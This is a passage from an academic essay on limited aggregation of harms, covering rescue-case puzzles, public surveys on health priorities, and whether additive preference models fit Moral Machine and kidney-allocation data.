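Now suppose the rescuer can choose any of the three. Someone is dying, so the fingers don't count, and B wins by 600 to 100. If A becomes impossible, the fingers count again and C wins. This is *menu dependence*, a change in the ranking of two options when a third is added or removed. The rescuer wouldn't choose A from the three, but whether A is available determines whether the rescuer saves the arms or the fingers. A model could reproduce these choices only if an option's score could change depending on the alternatives.

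### Can a sensible rule behave like this?

Voorhoeve accepts the pattern. In his view, a claim's relevance depends on which other claims it competes with, so removing the dying person changes the moral situation of everyone else. A person may insist on keeping a finger when a stranger would otherwise lose an arm, but not when a stranger would otherwise die. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with the problems of the cycle fails.

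In *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), Patrick Tomlin found a problem that arises even with two options if a group contains people with different harms. His case can be adapted to the severity scale. One group contains a dying person and the other contains two people who would each lose an arm, so the second group wins by 120 to 100. If one person who would lose a finger joins the first group and ten thousand such people join the second, the first group's total rises to 135, because a finger counts when compared with an arm. The second group's total stays at 120, because fingers do not count when compared with a death. The approach treats equal claims unequally, and the rescuer must switch to the first group although the second gained 9,999 more people than the first did. Mann, in *The relevance view* (2021), defends the approach against Tomlin's criticisms.

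Victor Tadros avoids this result by matching claims in rounds. The strongest claims cancel against the claims relevant to them, and whatever remains goes into the next round. The lost arms more than cancel the death, the fingers are then compared with fingers, and the second group wins. But this version lets a trivial benefit break a tie between two lives. Kamm imagined a rescuer with enough medicine to save either of two dying people. Saving the second would leave enough medicine to cure a third person's sore throat. Under Tadros's method, the two deaths cancel, and the second person is saved because of the sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should be irrelevant and each dying person should get an equal chance.

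Brown (2019), in *Is close enough good enough?*, surveys several precise versions of the idea that harms add up only if they are close enough, shows problems with them, and proposes a new version that he says avoids these problems. The choice of version matters for any test of a trained model, because the versions imply different answers in cases such as Tomlin's and Kamm's.

A fixed threshold removes the cycle more simply. Suppose that harms of severity 50 or more have lexical priority over harms below 50. Deaths and lost arms are then above the threshold and lost fingers below it, so the rescuer ranks B first, A second and C third on every menu. The drawback is that the boundary is abrupt, since one harm of 51 outranks a million harms of 49. The Netherlands uses this kind of boundary to decide which treatments to fund. According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve, its healthcare institute accepts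 costs of up to €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000 per QALY, with the higher limits for more severe illnesses. A burden below 0.1 QALY a year does not qualify for public money that could pay for life-saving treatment instead.

Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, shows that the cycle also causes trouble when the rescuer is uncertain. Without medicine, one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. A ship's captain has the medicine but is lost in fog and can reach only two of the islands. There are three equally likely positions:

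| Nearer island | Further island | Limited aggregation favours |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B |
| B | C | C |
| C | A | A |

Limited aggregation favours the further island in every position, so the captain seems to have good reason to head there without waiting for the fog to lift. But each islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whether the captain always heads for the further island or the nearer one. The nearer island means a shorter, less stressful wait, so every islander would prefer the captain to go there.

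A defender of limited aggregation therefore has to give up at least one of three attractive principles. The first is that if an action is right in every possible situation, it is right before we know which situation we are in. The second is that we should not choose an option that gives everyone a worse prospect. The third is that we should prefer a better prize to a worse one at the same odds. Kowalczyk expects defenders to reject one of the first two. If they compare people's expected harms, they will choose the nearer island, and if they compare the harms in each possible situation, they will choose the further one. Unlike earlier arguments about risk, the puzzle does not assume that people will accept a small chance of disaster for a small benefit. But it depends on the cycle, so it does not affect the fixed threshold.

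### What people answer

Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked members of the British public to advise the director of a healthcare system who could fund only one of two programmes. One programme would cure a fatal autoimmune disorder. In one version of the question, the other programme would cure a nail fungus that causes mild itching. In the second version, it would cure paraplegia (paralysis of the lower body). Each respondent answered both versions. The researchers recruited 446 people through Prolific, an online panel, and kept 389. Of the 57 they excluded, 53 had not rated the fatal disorder as hardest to live with, paraplegia next and the fungus last.

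Respondents first imagined that each programme would cure 100 people. They could choose a programme or say both deserved equal priority. Those who chose to cure the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to be an equally good choice. They could name a number, say there was one but they didn't know it, or say no number would be enough.

Seventy-one percent said that no number would be enough in the comparison with nail fungus, but only 13% said so in the comparison with paraplegia. Combining each person's two answers gives the following pattern.

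| Answers | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Some number would be enough for both conditions (full aggregation) | 12% |
| Some number for paraplegia, none for nail fungus (limited aggregation) | 33% |
| No number for either condition | 12% |
| None of these | 44% |

These shares include people who gave equal priority to paraplegia and the fatal disorder, provided they had rated the two within ten points of each other on a 100-point scale. Without this allowance, the share for full aggregation falls to 10% and the share for limited aggregation to 25%. The researchers chose the ten-point margin after collecting the data, so the lower figures deserve as much attention as the higher ones.

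The large "none of these" group surprised Luptakova and Voorhoeve. Most of these people gave equal priority to groups of the same size, even though they thought one condition was worse. Before the ten-point allowance, 39% did this for paraplegia and the fatal disorder. Some may have disliked the question. Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that about 20% of respondents may have reasoned, as Taurek did, that if a person may save themselves from paraplegia rather than save a stranger from death, an adviser may take either side. A forced choice like the one in the Moral Machine would have hidden all these answers.

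Four earlier surveys reviewed by Voorhoeve point the same way but have weaker designs. Ubel and colleagues (1996) asked how many cures of a small cyst, or of a brain growth that causes severe headaches, would equal the benefit of saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas (1998) compared saving ten newborn babies with treating a "very large number" of other people. Damschroder and colleagues (2007) compared curing ten people who were paralysed in all four limbs with curing up to a million people with paraplegia or one paralysed foot. Cowell and colleagues (2015) asked whether a large enough gain for one poor person could justify taking £1 from every rich person, however many there were.

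| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues | 42 university students | 35.7% accepted some number of brain growths but no number of cysts |
| Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas | 83 Spanish students | Majorities put the babies ahead of treating moderate pain, but put treating large burdens ahead of the babies |
| Damschroder and colleagues | 827 people, chosen to represent the US population | About 19.5% accepted some number of people with paraplegia but no number with a paralysed foot |
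| Cowell and colleagues | 642 British and Norwegian students | 33.0% would take the £1 but rejected absolute priority for the worst off |

The 19.5% is Voorhoeve's estimate. In the original survey, 40% always favoured the ten people over a million with a paralysed foot, and 7% always favoured them over a million with paraplegia. When the researchers asked those who always favoured the ten whether any number of people in the world would change their minds, 59% said no. Voorhoeve assumed this share was the same for both conditions. He regards the result as a minimum, since a paralysed foot is still a serious harm. The £1 question is harder to interpret, because a rich person may not notice losing £1 and some students may object to forced transfers.

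Kneer and Viehoff adapted four conditions from Ubel and colleagues: appendicitis, a brain growth, chronic knee damage and a cyst. They asked Americans how many patients with a milder condition a hospital manager would have to be able to treat before choosing them over ten patients with a worse one. Of the 77 respondents who passed the checks, 58% answered "no number" for some of the six pairs, 39% for all of them, and 3% for none. When the pair was appendicitis and cysts, 94% answered "no number".

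The wording of the question makes a large difference. Only 4.8% of Ubel's students said that curing any number of brain growths would never equal the benefit of saving ten people from appendicitis. When Kneer and Viehoff asked what the manager should choose, 68% said no number would be enough. Both samples were small and came from different groups, but Voorhoeve notes that Damschroder and colleagues also found many more refusals when they asked about choices rather than benefits. A respondent can consistently say that curing a million cysts is a greater total benefit and still think it wrong to let ten people die for it. Across the health surveys, people are more willing to let numbers count when the harms are closer in severity, but the share of people who hold each view varies between surveys.

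### Trouble with large numbers, or respect for the person with most at stake?

People who say that no number of cysts could outweigh a life may simply be bad at imagining a billion cysts. Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll observe that saving 88 people hardly feels different from saving 87. According to Voorhoeve, this could explain the survey answers only if the felt value of curing cysts levelled off below the value of ten lives, while the felt value of curing brain growths rose above it. Refusing to add would then be a mistake, because the billionth patient suffers as much as the first.

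Some evidence suggests that people compress large numbers. When asked to place numbers on a line from 0 to 10, kindergarten children put 3 in the middle, as do members of Amazonian tribes without formal schooling. But fourth graders put it about three-tenths of the way along, so education seems to correct the error. The untrained number sense is also roughly logarithmic, and logarithms grow without limit. If felt value followed such a curve, enough cysts would still outweigh ten lives.

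Voorhoeve's own explanation is that people respect the person with most at stake. If so, respondents should refuse to add up a harm exactly when they think a person must accept it to save a stranger's life. Kneer and Viehoff tested this with 138 people. In the first question, a hospital near a sawmill could either treat many patients with severed fingers or save one patient with a head injury each quarter. About 66% said that no number of severed fingers could outweigh the life. In the second, respondents chose the worst injury they would be morally required to accept to rescue someone from a burning building.

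The correlation between the answers was weak (0.16) and not quite statistically significant. Of those who refused to add up fingers, 41% also said they were not required to give up even one finger to save a life, which contradicts Voorhoeve's prediction. Among those willing to add, 60% said the same. This difference is in the direction he predicted and is statistically significant (p = 0.03), so the experiment slightly supports his explanation. It cannot show whether his moral argument is correct, because people's views about self-sacrifice may be mistaken.

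Cases like Kamm's sore throat provide a different kind of evidence because they contain no large numbers. Kneer and Viehoff asked 109 people about a woman who can give a snakebite antidote to only one of two dying victims. If she saves the second, she can also cure the mild headache of that victim's husband. Anyone who simply adds up benefits should save the second victim, but 55% said she should toss a coin. When the husband would otherwise have a mild headache every week for life, only 22% chose the coin and 67% chose the second victim.

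*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a similar result with 309 people, of whom 65% chose the coin for the single headache and 37% for the recurring one. In another experiment, an emergency operator can send an ambulance to only one of two drivers, each of whom will be paralysed without it. About half the respondents tossed a coin when a second person at one accident had a bruised ankle, but about 60% sent the ambulance there when that person would otherwise lose a finger. Each case involves only three people, so the respondents can't have lost track of the numbers. Many seem to think that some benefits are too small to decide who is saved from a grave harm. But these cases also involve a wish to give people fair chances, and that wish may not explain why people refuse to add up cysts.

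The A-B-C cycle would make a sharper test. Respondents who choose ten arms over one death, and one death over ten thousand fingers, would also compare the ten arms with the ten thousand fingers. If they give each group a felt value that levels off as numbers grow, they must choose the arms. If they follow Aggregate Relevant Claims with the half rule, they will choose the fingers. The groups must stay the same size in all three comparisons. Luptakova and Voorhoeve did not ask respondents to compare nail fungus with paraplegia, and Kneer and Viehoff started each comparison with ten patients, so neither survey could detect the cycle. Even in this test, choosing the arms would not show that a respondent is bad at imagining large numbers, because someone with a fixed threshold would choose them too.

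## Adding up people in models of driving dilemmas

The health surveys asked people how many smaller harms would outweigh a death. Researchers who model driving dilemmas instead assume a formula for combining the characters on each side, then look for the weights that best predict which side people spare. The formula is nearly always a sum. Whether a good fit shows that people add up lives depends on how well other formulas would have fitted and on which groups people had to choose between.

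### From a visitor's clicks to a car's decision

Noothigattu and colleagues started from 18,254,285 comparisons made by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine. Their method has four steps.

1. They describe each outcome by 22 features: whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of the 20 types. A 23rd feature gives the total number of characters.
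2. For each visitor, they fit a weight for every feature. An outcome's score is the sum of each weight times its feature, and the Thurstone formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability.
3. They average the weights of all the visitors.
4. The car scores its available options with the average weights and takes the highest.

The second step treats a preference for larger groups as extra weight on every character. The total is the sum of the 20 character counts, so adding 0.1 to the total's weight and subtracting 0.1 from each character's weight leaves every score unchanged. Some visitors may spare the bigger group whether it is bigger by one or by four, but the model can only represent them as people for whom each extra life adds a fixed amount.

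The average visitor made only about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights. Some set of weights will usually reproduce all 14 answers, and doubling those weights improves the fit further, so the answers alone don't determine the weights. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 comparisons may be too few. In a simulation with 20 features and 20 voters, their method found the right group choice 74.6% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 88.2% with 100. They expect much of the noise to cancel out across 1.3 million visitors. Random errors do cancel, but if visitors don't add up characters at all, the model is wrong about everyone in the same way, and averaging won't remove that error.

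The third step saves time, because a car with failed brakes must act before it could run 1.3 million models. It works because each score is a weighted sum, so scoring an outcome with the average weights gives exactly the average of the visitors' own scores. Noothigattu and colleagues chose weighted sums to illustrate their approach. They note that this choice keeps the fitting manageable, and that a richer model of each visitor would need new methods for both fitting and averaging.

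In the reported results, the averaged model picks the winner of a vote among the visitors' fitted models 98.2% of the time when the car has two options and 95.1% when it has ten. Averaging the weights therefore loses little, but this comparison uses no new human answers, so the figures could be just as high if the fitted models misdescribed the visitors. A food charity in Pittsburgh provided a better test of prediction. Many of its few dozen participants compared as many as 100 pairs, and models built with the same approach predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

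### Scoring traits instead of characters

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, also use a sum, but they learn more from each visitor's few answers. They first replace characters with traits, so a female doctor counts once towards "female" and once towards "doctor". To score a side, they multiply each trait's weight by the number of characters who have it, then add the results. This is still a sum over characters, because each character contributes the total of their traits' weights. It also adds the restriction that being a doctor must be worth the same for a man as for a woman.

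They then assume that visitors from the same country or culture resemble each other. Visitors' weights vary around a group average, which they call the group norm, and the model learns which weights tend to rise together. If people who favour infants usually favour pregnant women too, a visitor's choice to spare an infant changes the model's predictions about how that visitor will treat both infants and pregnant women.

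Kim and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to eight judgements from each visitor and predicting the next five, using samples of 4 to 128 visitors. They compared it with simpler versions that left out the traits, the individual weights or the group norm, and found that each of these parts improved prediction. But all the versions add up values, so comparing them cannot show whether adding is right.

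Kim and colleagues also looked at response times in 22,451 judgements by 1,727 American visitors. People took longer over dilemmas for which the model predicted a nearly even split. Kim and colleagues count this as support for their model, but any model that picked out the close cases would show the same pattern. People may hesitate because they cannot compare the two outcomes, not because the outcomes seem nearly equal.

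*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) says Kim and colleagues assume that respondents decide as utilitarians. That description is slightly too narrow, because their formula can also give weight to crossing on red, which a utilitarian would not count in itself. The stronger assumption is that a person adds the same amount to their side's total whoever else is in the dilemma.

Researchers still use the formula. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as voters, each with 24 weights fitted by the Bradley–Terry model. It excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and countries whose model matches less than half of its own training answers, a low bar for a choice between two options. The countries then vote on 10,000 invented dilemmas whose features are random numbers between −1 and 1. No visitor judged such outcomes, so these votes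 depend on the formula's sum holding far beyond the data.

### Testing the sum against a neural network

Agrawal and colleagues wanted to know how much a sum leaves out. They took 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and gave each side this value:

value of a side = u₁n₁ + u₂n₂ + … + u₂₀n₂₀

Here n is the number of characters of each type on that side, and u is the fitted utility of one such character. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two sides' values into a probability.

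Suppose u is 1.3 for a girl and 0.3 for an old man, and the car must hit either one girl or five old men. The girl's side is worth 1.3 and the old men's side is worth 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so the model predicts that 55% of people will save the old men. With four old men, their side is worth only 1.2, so the model predicts that most people will save the girl. In this model, one girl counts as much as about 4.3 old men.

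Agrawal and colleagues compared this model with three others. A rule-based model ignores who the pedestrians are and uses only the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing. A hybrid combines those penalties with the sum. A neural network receives the same facts as the hybrid but can combine them in any way that helps prediction. It could, for example, learn that a girl matters more when she is the only child in the dilemma. The network has over 3,000 adjustable numbers and the hybrid has 22.

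*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the study, used 12,478,340 decisions. Both versions held back a fifth of the data from training and tested the models on it.

| Model | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every character | 57.1% | – |
| One weight for humans, one for animals | 63.0% | – |
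| Two rules only | – | 63.0% |
| Sum over characters | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| Hybrid: sum plus two rules | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Hybrid plus six contrasts | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| Final model with further interactions | – | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 77.4% | 76.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. No model can reach 100%, because people answer the same dilemma differently. Agrawal and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 80.4% by predicting the majority's answer to each dilemma, although this estimate is somewhat high because it uses the same answers it predicts. The plain sum closes 72% of the gap between guessing and that ceiling, the hybrid 84% and the network 88%.

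The network outperformed the sum and the hybrid only with a great deal of data. On small samples it did badly, while the two simpler models already did well. More data barely changed the simpler models, but the network kept improving, and in the earlier version it overtook them at around 100,000 decisions. In a laboratory study with a few hundred participants, the simple formula would have looked better, and the results would not have shown what it leaves out.

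The formula in the earlier version, as printed, records only whether a character type is present, so three girls would count the same as one. If the researchers fitted it that way, the version that ignored numbers was slightly more accurate than the later version, which counts each character. The comparison is rough because the two versions used different subsets of the data, but it is a first sign that these accuracy figures provide little evidence about whether values add up.

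### What the network had learned

To improve the simple model, Agrawal and colleagues looked for patterns in the dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the network's. They didn't rely on comparing the model directly with people's answers because, with millions of answers, many of the largest disagreements are flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. The researchers found 44 similar dilemmas, in which only 11.3% to 25.5% chose to kill the humans. The network's predictions smooth out such oddities. They call the method scientific regret minimization because it concentrates on errors that a better model could have avoided.

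The first pattern involved humans and animals. In one dilemma from the earlier version, the car is heading for a man crossing illegally, and it can swerve and hit a cat crossing legally. About 69% of people saved the man, but the hybrid predicted 31%. These illustrative weights reproduce the error: 0.7 for the man, 0.2 for the cat, and penalties of 1.0 for crossing illegally and 0.3 for swerving.

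| Model | Save the man | Save the cat | Predicted share saving the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.7 − 1.0 − 0.3 = −0.6 | 0.2 | 31% |
| Hybrid plus 1.6 for humans against animals | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 | 0.2 | 69% |

The two penalties together outweigh the difference between a man and a cat. Raising the man's weight would correct the prediction for this dilemma, but it would also change the prediction in every other dilemma that includes a man. Agrawal and colleagues instead added a bonus that applies only when the choice is between humans and animals. They did the same for old against young, more against fewer, male against female, large against athletic, and high against low status. The Moral Machine's designers had built dilemmas around these six contrasts without telling visitors, and the network had learned them from the characters.

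Adding every two-way and three-way combination of features, starting with 1,562 features, reached 75.9%, just below the 76.0% that the hybrid reached with the six contrasts. Each contrast depends on all the characters on both sides at once, so combinations of two or three features cannot express it.

Three further interactions emerged in later rounds, and Agrawal and colleagues tested them in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 online workers. In the first, the bonus for humans over animals gave criminals too much weight in the model, so they added a separate term to reduce the bonus for criminals. In the experiment, 63% to 78% of people saved a criminal rather than a dog, compared with 79% to 91% for a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man.

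The second interaction contradicts the sum most directly. If an adult woman joins each side of a choice between a girl and an old woman, the sum's prediction stays the same because the two added women cancel out. Visitors' answers hardly changed when the children's side was crossing legally or there was no signal. When it was crossing illegally, adding an adult to each side reduced the share of visitors who saved the children's side by 11 to 13 percentage points, from 66% to 53% in one version. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who cross illegally on their own, but not when an adult is with them.

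The follow-up experiment is harder to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues present it as confirmation, and three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant. But their supplementary table lists the children's side as saved more often with the adult than without (81% versus 73% in the clearest case). Either the column headings are swapped or the effect was the opposite of what they predicted.

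Some ways of preparing the data would hide this interaction completely. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) encodes a Moral Machine dilemma as the difference between the two sides' features. If each side includes an adult, the two cancel out before training begins, so even a neural network could not learn that their presence matters.

The third interaction involved crossings without a signal. People treated the missing signal as halfway between a legal and an illegal crossing when the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, but almost as an illegal crossing when it was heading for a man or a large person. In the original data, 19% saved an adult man in the car's path when there was no signal, below the 39% midpoint between the legal and illegal cases. The experiment found the same asymmetry.

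### A sum with bonuses

The final model still adds up weighted terms, but many of them no longer belong to individual characters. It gives a man a weight of 0.339, a dog 0.333 and a criminal −0.093. Most of the preference for humans is now in a separate bonus of 1.034 for humans against animals, so the individual weights alone would make a dog seem nearly equal to a man.

Bigman and Gray (2020) give another reason not to read such weights as values. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, they argue that people's apparent wish to treat human lives unequally comes from the Moral Machine's trolley-style format, citing several studies that used a revised format.

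The bonuses also provide some evidence about whether people add up characters. If they do, the gap between five women and five men should be five times the gap between one woman and one man. If they respond only to the contrast between women and men, the gap should stay the same. The table gives these gaps, calculated from the final model's weights without the terms for the car's path and the signal, which do not depend on group size.

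| Side with the higher score | One against one | Five against five | Five against five in a pure sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman over man | 0.39 | 0.48 | 1.97 |
| Boy over old man | 0.58 | 1.31 | 2.92 |
| Male athlete over large man | 0.54 | 1.50 | 2.68 |
| Man over dog | 1.04 | 1.06 | 5.20 |

In all four rows, the gap grows much less than a pure sum would require, and for sex and species it hardly grows at all. The pattern is similar for group size. The larger group gets a bonus of 0.800 whatever the margin, so one extra man adds 1.14 and four extra men add 2.16, less than twice as much. Agrawal and colleagues list no margins of error for these weights, and when terms overlap, the weight of one can include part of another's effect, so the exact figures are not very reliable. They still suggest that visitors noticed what kind of choice they faced as well as how many lives were at stake.

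This makes little difference to accuracy, which depends only on which side has the higher score. The contrasts mostly change the size of the gap between the scores, so the hybrid gained only 0.8 percentage points from them in the earlier version and 0.4 in the later one.

The bonuses also change what a score means. The man gets his extra 1.6 only if everyone on the other side is an animal, so his side has no fixed value. With the earlier illustrative weights, and ignoring swerves, signals and the other bonuses, the model can even choose in a cycle:

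- One man (0.7 + 1.6 = 2.3) beats five cats (1.0).
- Five cats (1.0) beat an old man with three cats (0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9), because that side is mixed and gets no bonus.
- The old man with three cats (0.9) beats the one man (0.7).

A model with bonuses can therefore predict answers in pairs but cannot always rank three options. The car designed by Noothigattu and colleagues could not use such a model unchanged, because their final step gives each option one score and picks the highest. Brown's argument implies that a sum can fit almost any pattern of answers if enough features are added. The stronger claim that each character contributes the same amount in every dilemma fits the answers less well.

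### Small groups, and every harm a death

Even a perfect fit would not settle the main question, because most of the dilemmas do not test it. In ten of the 13, the groups are the same size, so the side with the higher total also has the higher average, and a visitor who judges a group by its average member chooses the same side as one who adds. In two others, one group has extra members, and sparing the larger group fits a simple rule of saving more lives as well as it fits a sum. Only the one remaining dilemma in each session could help to tell these kinds of visitors apart.

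The type of harm never varies either. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well language models imitate human answers, describes Moral Machine dilemmas in text and lists the characters on both sides under the heading "Dead". If all human deaths count as equal harms, none is too small to count against another, so limited and full aggregation imply the same choice in every dilemma between human groups. They could differ if an old person's death counts as a much smaller loss than a child's, but the website never asked visitors how they compare the two losses. Noothigattu and colleagues list the lack of information about degrees of harm and about probabilities as a limitation.

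Studies that give these dilemmas to language models have the same limits. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) generates 10,000 scenarios and summarises each model's answers as nine average effects, including the effect of having more characters on a side. A model that favours the larger group more strongly with each extra life could have the same average effect as one that favours it equally strongly whatever the margin, and the two would then score as equally close to human judgement.

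Animal deaths are the closest example in the data of lesser harms that might or might not add up. With the illustrative weights and the bonus, one man is worth 2.3 and each cat 0.2, so the model favors saving twelve cats over one man. A person who thinks no number of cats could outweigh a man would give the same answers as the model in every dilemma with up to five cats, and the Moral Machine never shows more than five characters on a side.

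## Weighing unlike considerations in models of kidney allocation

Respondents in kidney surveys never have to weigh several people against one, but they must combine age, drinking, dependants, expected years of life and other features with no obvious common unit. Researchers who model the answers usually give each feature a weight and add up the results.

### From patients to weights

To choose the features, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 online workers which attributes a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and which it ought not to. Eighty answers were in favour of counting age and ten were against, but the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Behaviour that affects health got 53 answers for and 5 against, and general health got 44 for and 9 against. Dependants came fourth, with 18 for and 5 against. The researchers left them out, but later studies included them.

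The researchers used the answers to their main survey to fit a Bradley–Terry strength for each of the eight patient profiles. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) lists all eight strengths, so readers can check whether an additive model would have fitted. The healthy 30-year-old who drank little has a strength of 1.000. Heavy drinking alone lowers this to 0.103, a history of skin cancer alone to 0.236, and being 70 alone to 0.070. Because a strength is the exponential of a score, adding scores means multiplying strengths. If the disadvantages add up, the strength of a patient with two of them should equal the product of the two separate strengths.

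| Patient's disadvantages | Fitted strength | Product of separate strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinking and cancer | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Age 70 and heavy drinking | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Age 70 and cancer | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| All three | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Every fitted strength is higher than the product, so an extra disadvantage counts for slightly less when the patient already has one. The strengths imply that people choose a light drinker over an otherwise identical heavy drinker between 85% and 91% of the time, depending on the patients' age and health. If the values added up, that percentage would be constant. But each feature has only two values, so we can't tell from the survey whether respondents care about each extra drink or only about whether someone drinks heavily. The survey also pools the answers of 289 people, so differences in how they weigh the features may cancel out.

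Freedman then fit a weighted sum in which the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary from person to person. This allows one respondent to care mostly about age and another mostly about drinking, but it still assumes that each respondent adds the considerations together.

### One rate for every trade

Suppose a model gives a patient 1 point for each dependant and 0.5 points for each year the patient can expect to live after the transplant. Patient X has one dependant and 20 expected years. Patient Y has three dependants and 18 expected years.

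- **X:** 1 + (0.5 × 20) = 11
- **Y:** 3 + (0.5 × 18) = 12

The model chooses Y. It treats one dependant as worth two years of life, whether that dependant is the first or the fifth and whether the patient is young or old. Enough of one feature can make up for any shortfall in another.

Someone who asks only whether a patient has any dependants will see a tie between X and Y on that point and choose X, who would live longer. Lowering the weight on dependants would reproduce this choice but could get others wrong. Suppose the same person prefers a patient with one dependant and 18 years to a patient with none and 20 years. The two years are worth 1 point, so this preference requires a dependant to be worth more than 1 point. Choosing X over Y requires two extra dependants to be worth less than 1 point in total, or less than 0.5 each. No weight satisfies both conditions, and changing the weight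 on life-years moves both limits in proportion.

A sum can still describe this person if the modeller changes what goes into it. The modeller could give 3 points for having any dependants, however many, and keep 0.5 for each year. X now gets 13 and Y gets 12, while the patient with one dependant and 18 years gets 12 and the childless patient gets 10. The score is still additive, but this person's choices violate the assumption that a feature's contribution rises in a straight line.

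### What twenty people said about their choices

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether people reason in a way that such models can capture. They interviewed 20 members of the American public, recruited through Prolific, and asked them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. Interviewees first said which patient features mattered and why. They then chose between two patients three times, explaining their reasoning as they went. The first pair set two features that the interviewee had called relevant against each other, and the second and third pairs were the same for everyone.

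Half of the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Three considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many. One of them compared a child losing a parent with two children losing a parent and said that "the suffering is enormous in both situations". This person was refusing to add up harms to different people, even though the number of dependants looks like an ordinary feature of a single patient.

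Interviewees also treated the same feature differently depending on context. Two said that dependants matter only if they are young, or if the patient is young enough to make that likely. Another gave waiting time more weight in the third comparison than in the second because the two patients in the third were closer on everything else. A model can account for the first pattern by adding a feature for young dependants. The second is harder to model because the importance of a patient's waiting time depends on the other patient, and a score based on one patient alone can't capture that.

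When the features favoured different patients, eight interviewees based at least one choice on a single prominent feature. In the third comparison, one patient had a dependant and would gain 10 years, while the other had none and would gain 20. One interviewee chose the patient who would gain more years. Another thought the advantages cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longest. Four awarded points, in some cases by counting the features that favoured each patient and giving the important ones extra weight.

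Keswani and colleagues conclude that thresholds violate the additivity that linear models assume. This is true of a cut-off on the difference between two patients, but a cut-off on a feature's own value, such as "any dependants", fits into a sum, as the example of X and Y shows. Seven interviewees ignored differences that they considered small, and one described a strict order, comparing years of life first and then dependants, but "only if the first factor is close". Suppose "close" means within four years, and consider three invented patients.

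| Patient | Expected years | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| Dee | 20 | 0 |
| Eli | 17 | 1 |
| Fay | 14 | 2 |

Dee and Eli are close, so Eli gets the kidney because of his dependant. Eli and Fay are close, so Fay gets it. Dee and Fay are six years apart, so Dee gets it. These choices form a cycle, so no score of any kind can reproduce them. Counting the features that favour each patient can also produce a cycle, as it did for Ann, Ben and Cal.

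Three comparisons are too few to tell whether the interviewee would follow the rule into such a cycle. People may also give reasons that did not drive their choices. The interviews do contain some support for weighted sums. At the end, interviewees rated five descriptions of how they might have decided, including going with their gut and following if-then rules. Many said that assigning weights and adding them up matched their approach best, although they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Some seemed to be describing the policy they would recommend rather than how they had just decided.

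### The same questions ten times

Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about something during a single conversation. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured such changes over two weeks. Participants answered 60 kidney questions in each of up to ten sessions. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

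When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, people almost never changed their answers. On the three controversial questions in the second study, they gave their own most common answer only 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any of the six questions.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers, because they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. Their answers were less stable when a fitted weighted sum gave the two patients similar totals, with a correlation of 0.43 across the controversial questions. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this, but part of the correlation comes from how the researchers fitted the weights. They used all of a person's answers to fit that person's weights, so wavering on a question would itself pull the two totals together. People who find two patients incomparable could also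 waver in this way.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. As a benchmark, they invented a respondent who never wavers. In the first study, this respondent always favours the patient with more dependants, then breaks ties by less drinking, fewer crimes and more years gained. These are the average rates of agreement for logistic regression, which here is a weighted sum fitted to one person's choices:

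| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 85% | 83% |
| Different people | 80% | 78% |
| Invented respondent, different sessions | 90% | 89% |

Even the invented respondent, who is perfectly consistent, produces models that disagree about a tenth of the time, because 60 answers are too few to estimate the weights precisely. This imprecision accounts for more than half of the disagreement between models from a real person's sessions. The researchers read the remainder as evidence that people change how they decide. It could equally come from people who keep the same weights but answer close calls inconsistently, which the invented respondent never does.

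The gap of about five points in the table understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. The comparison between different people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, while the comparison of each person with themselves used models fitted to single sessions, which contain more fitting error. Still, a designer who surveys people once will get weights that partly reflect the day of the survey.

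### Letting respondents toss a coin

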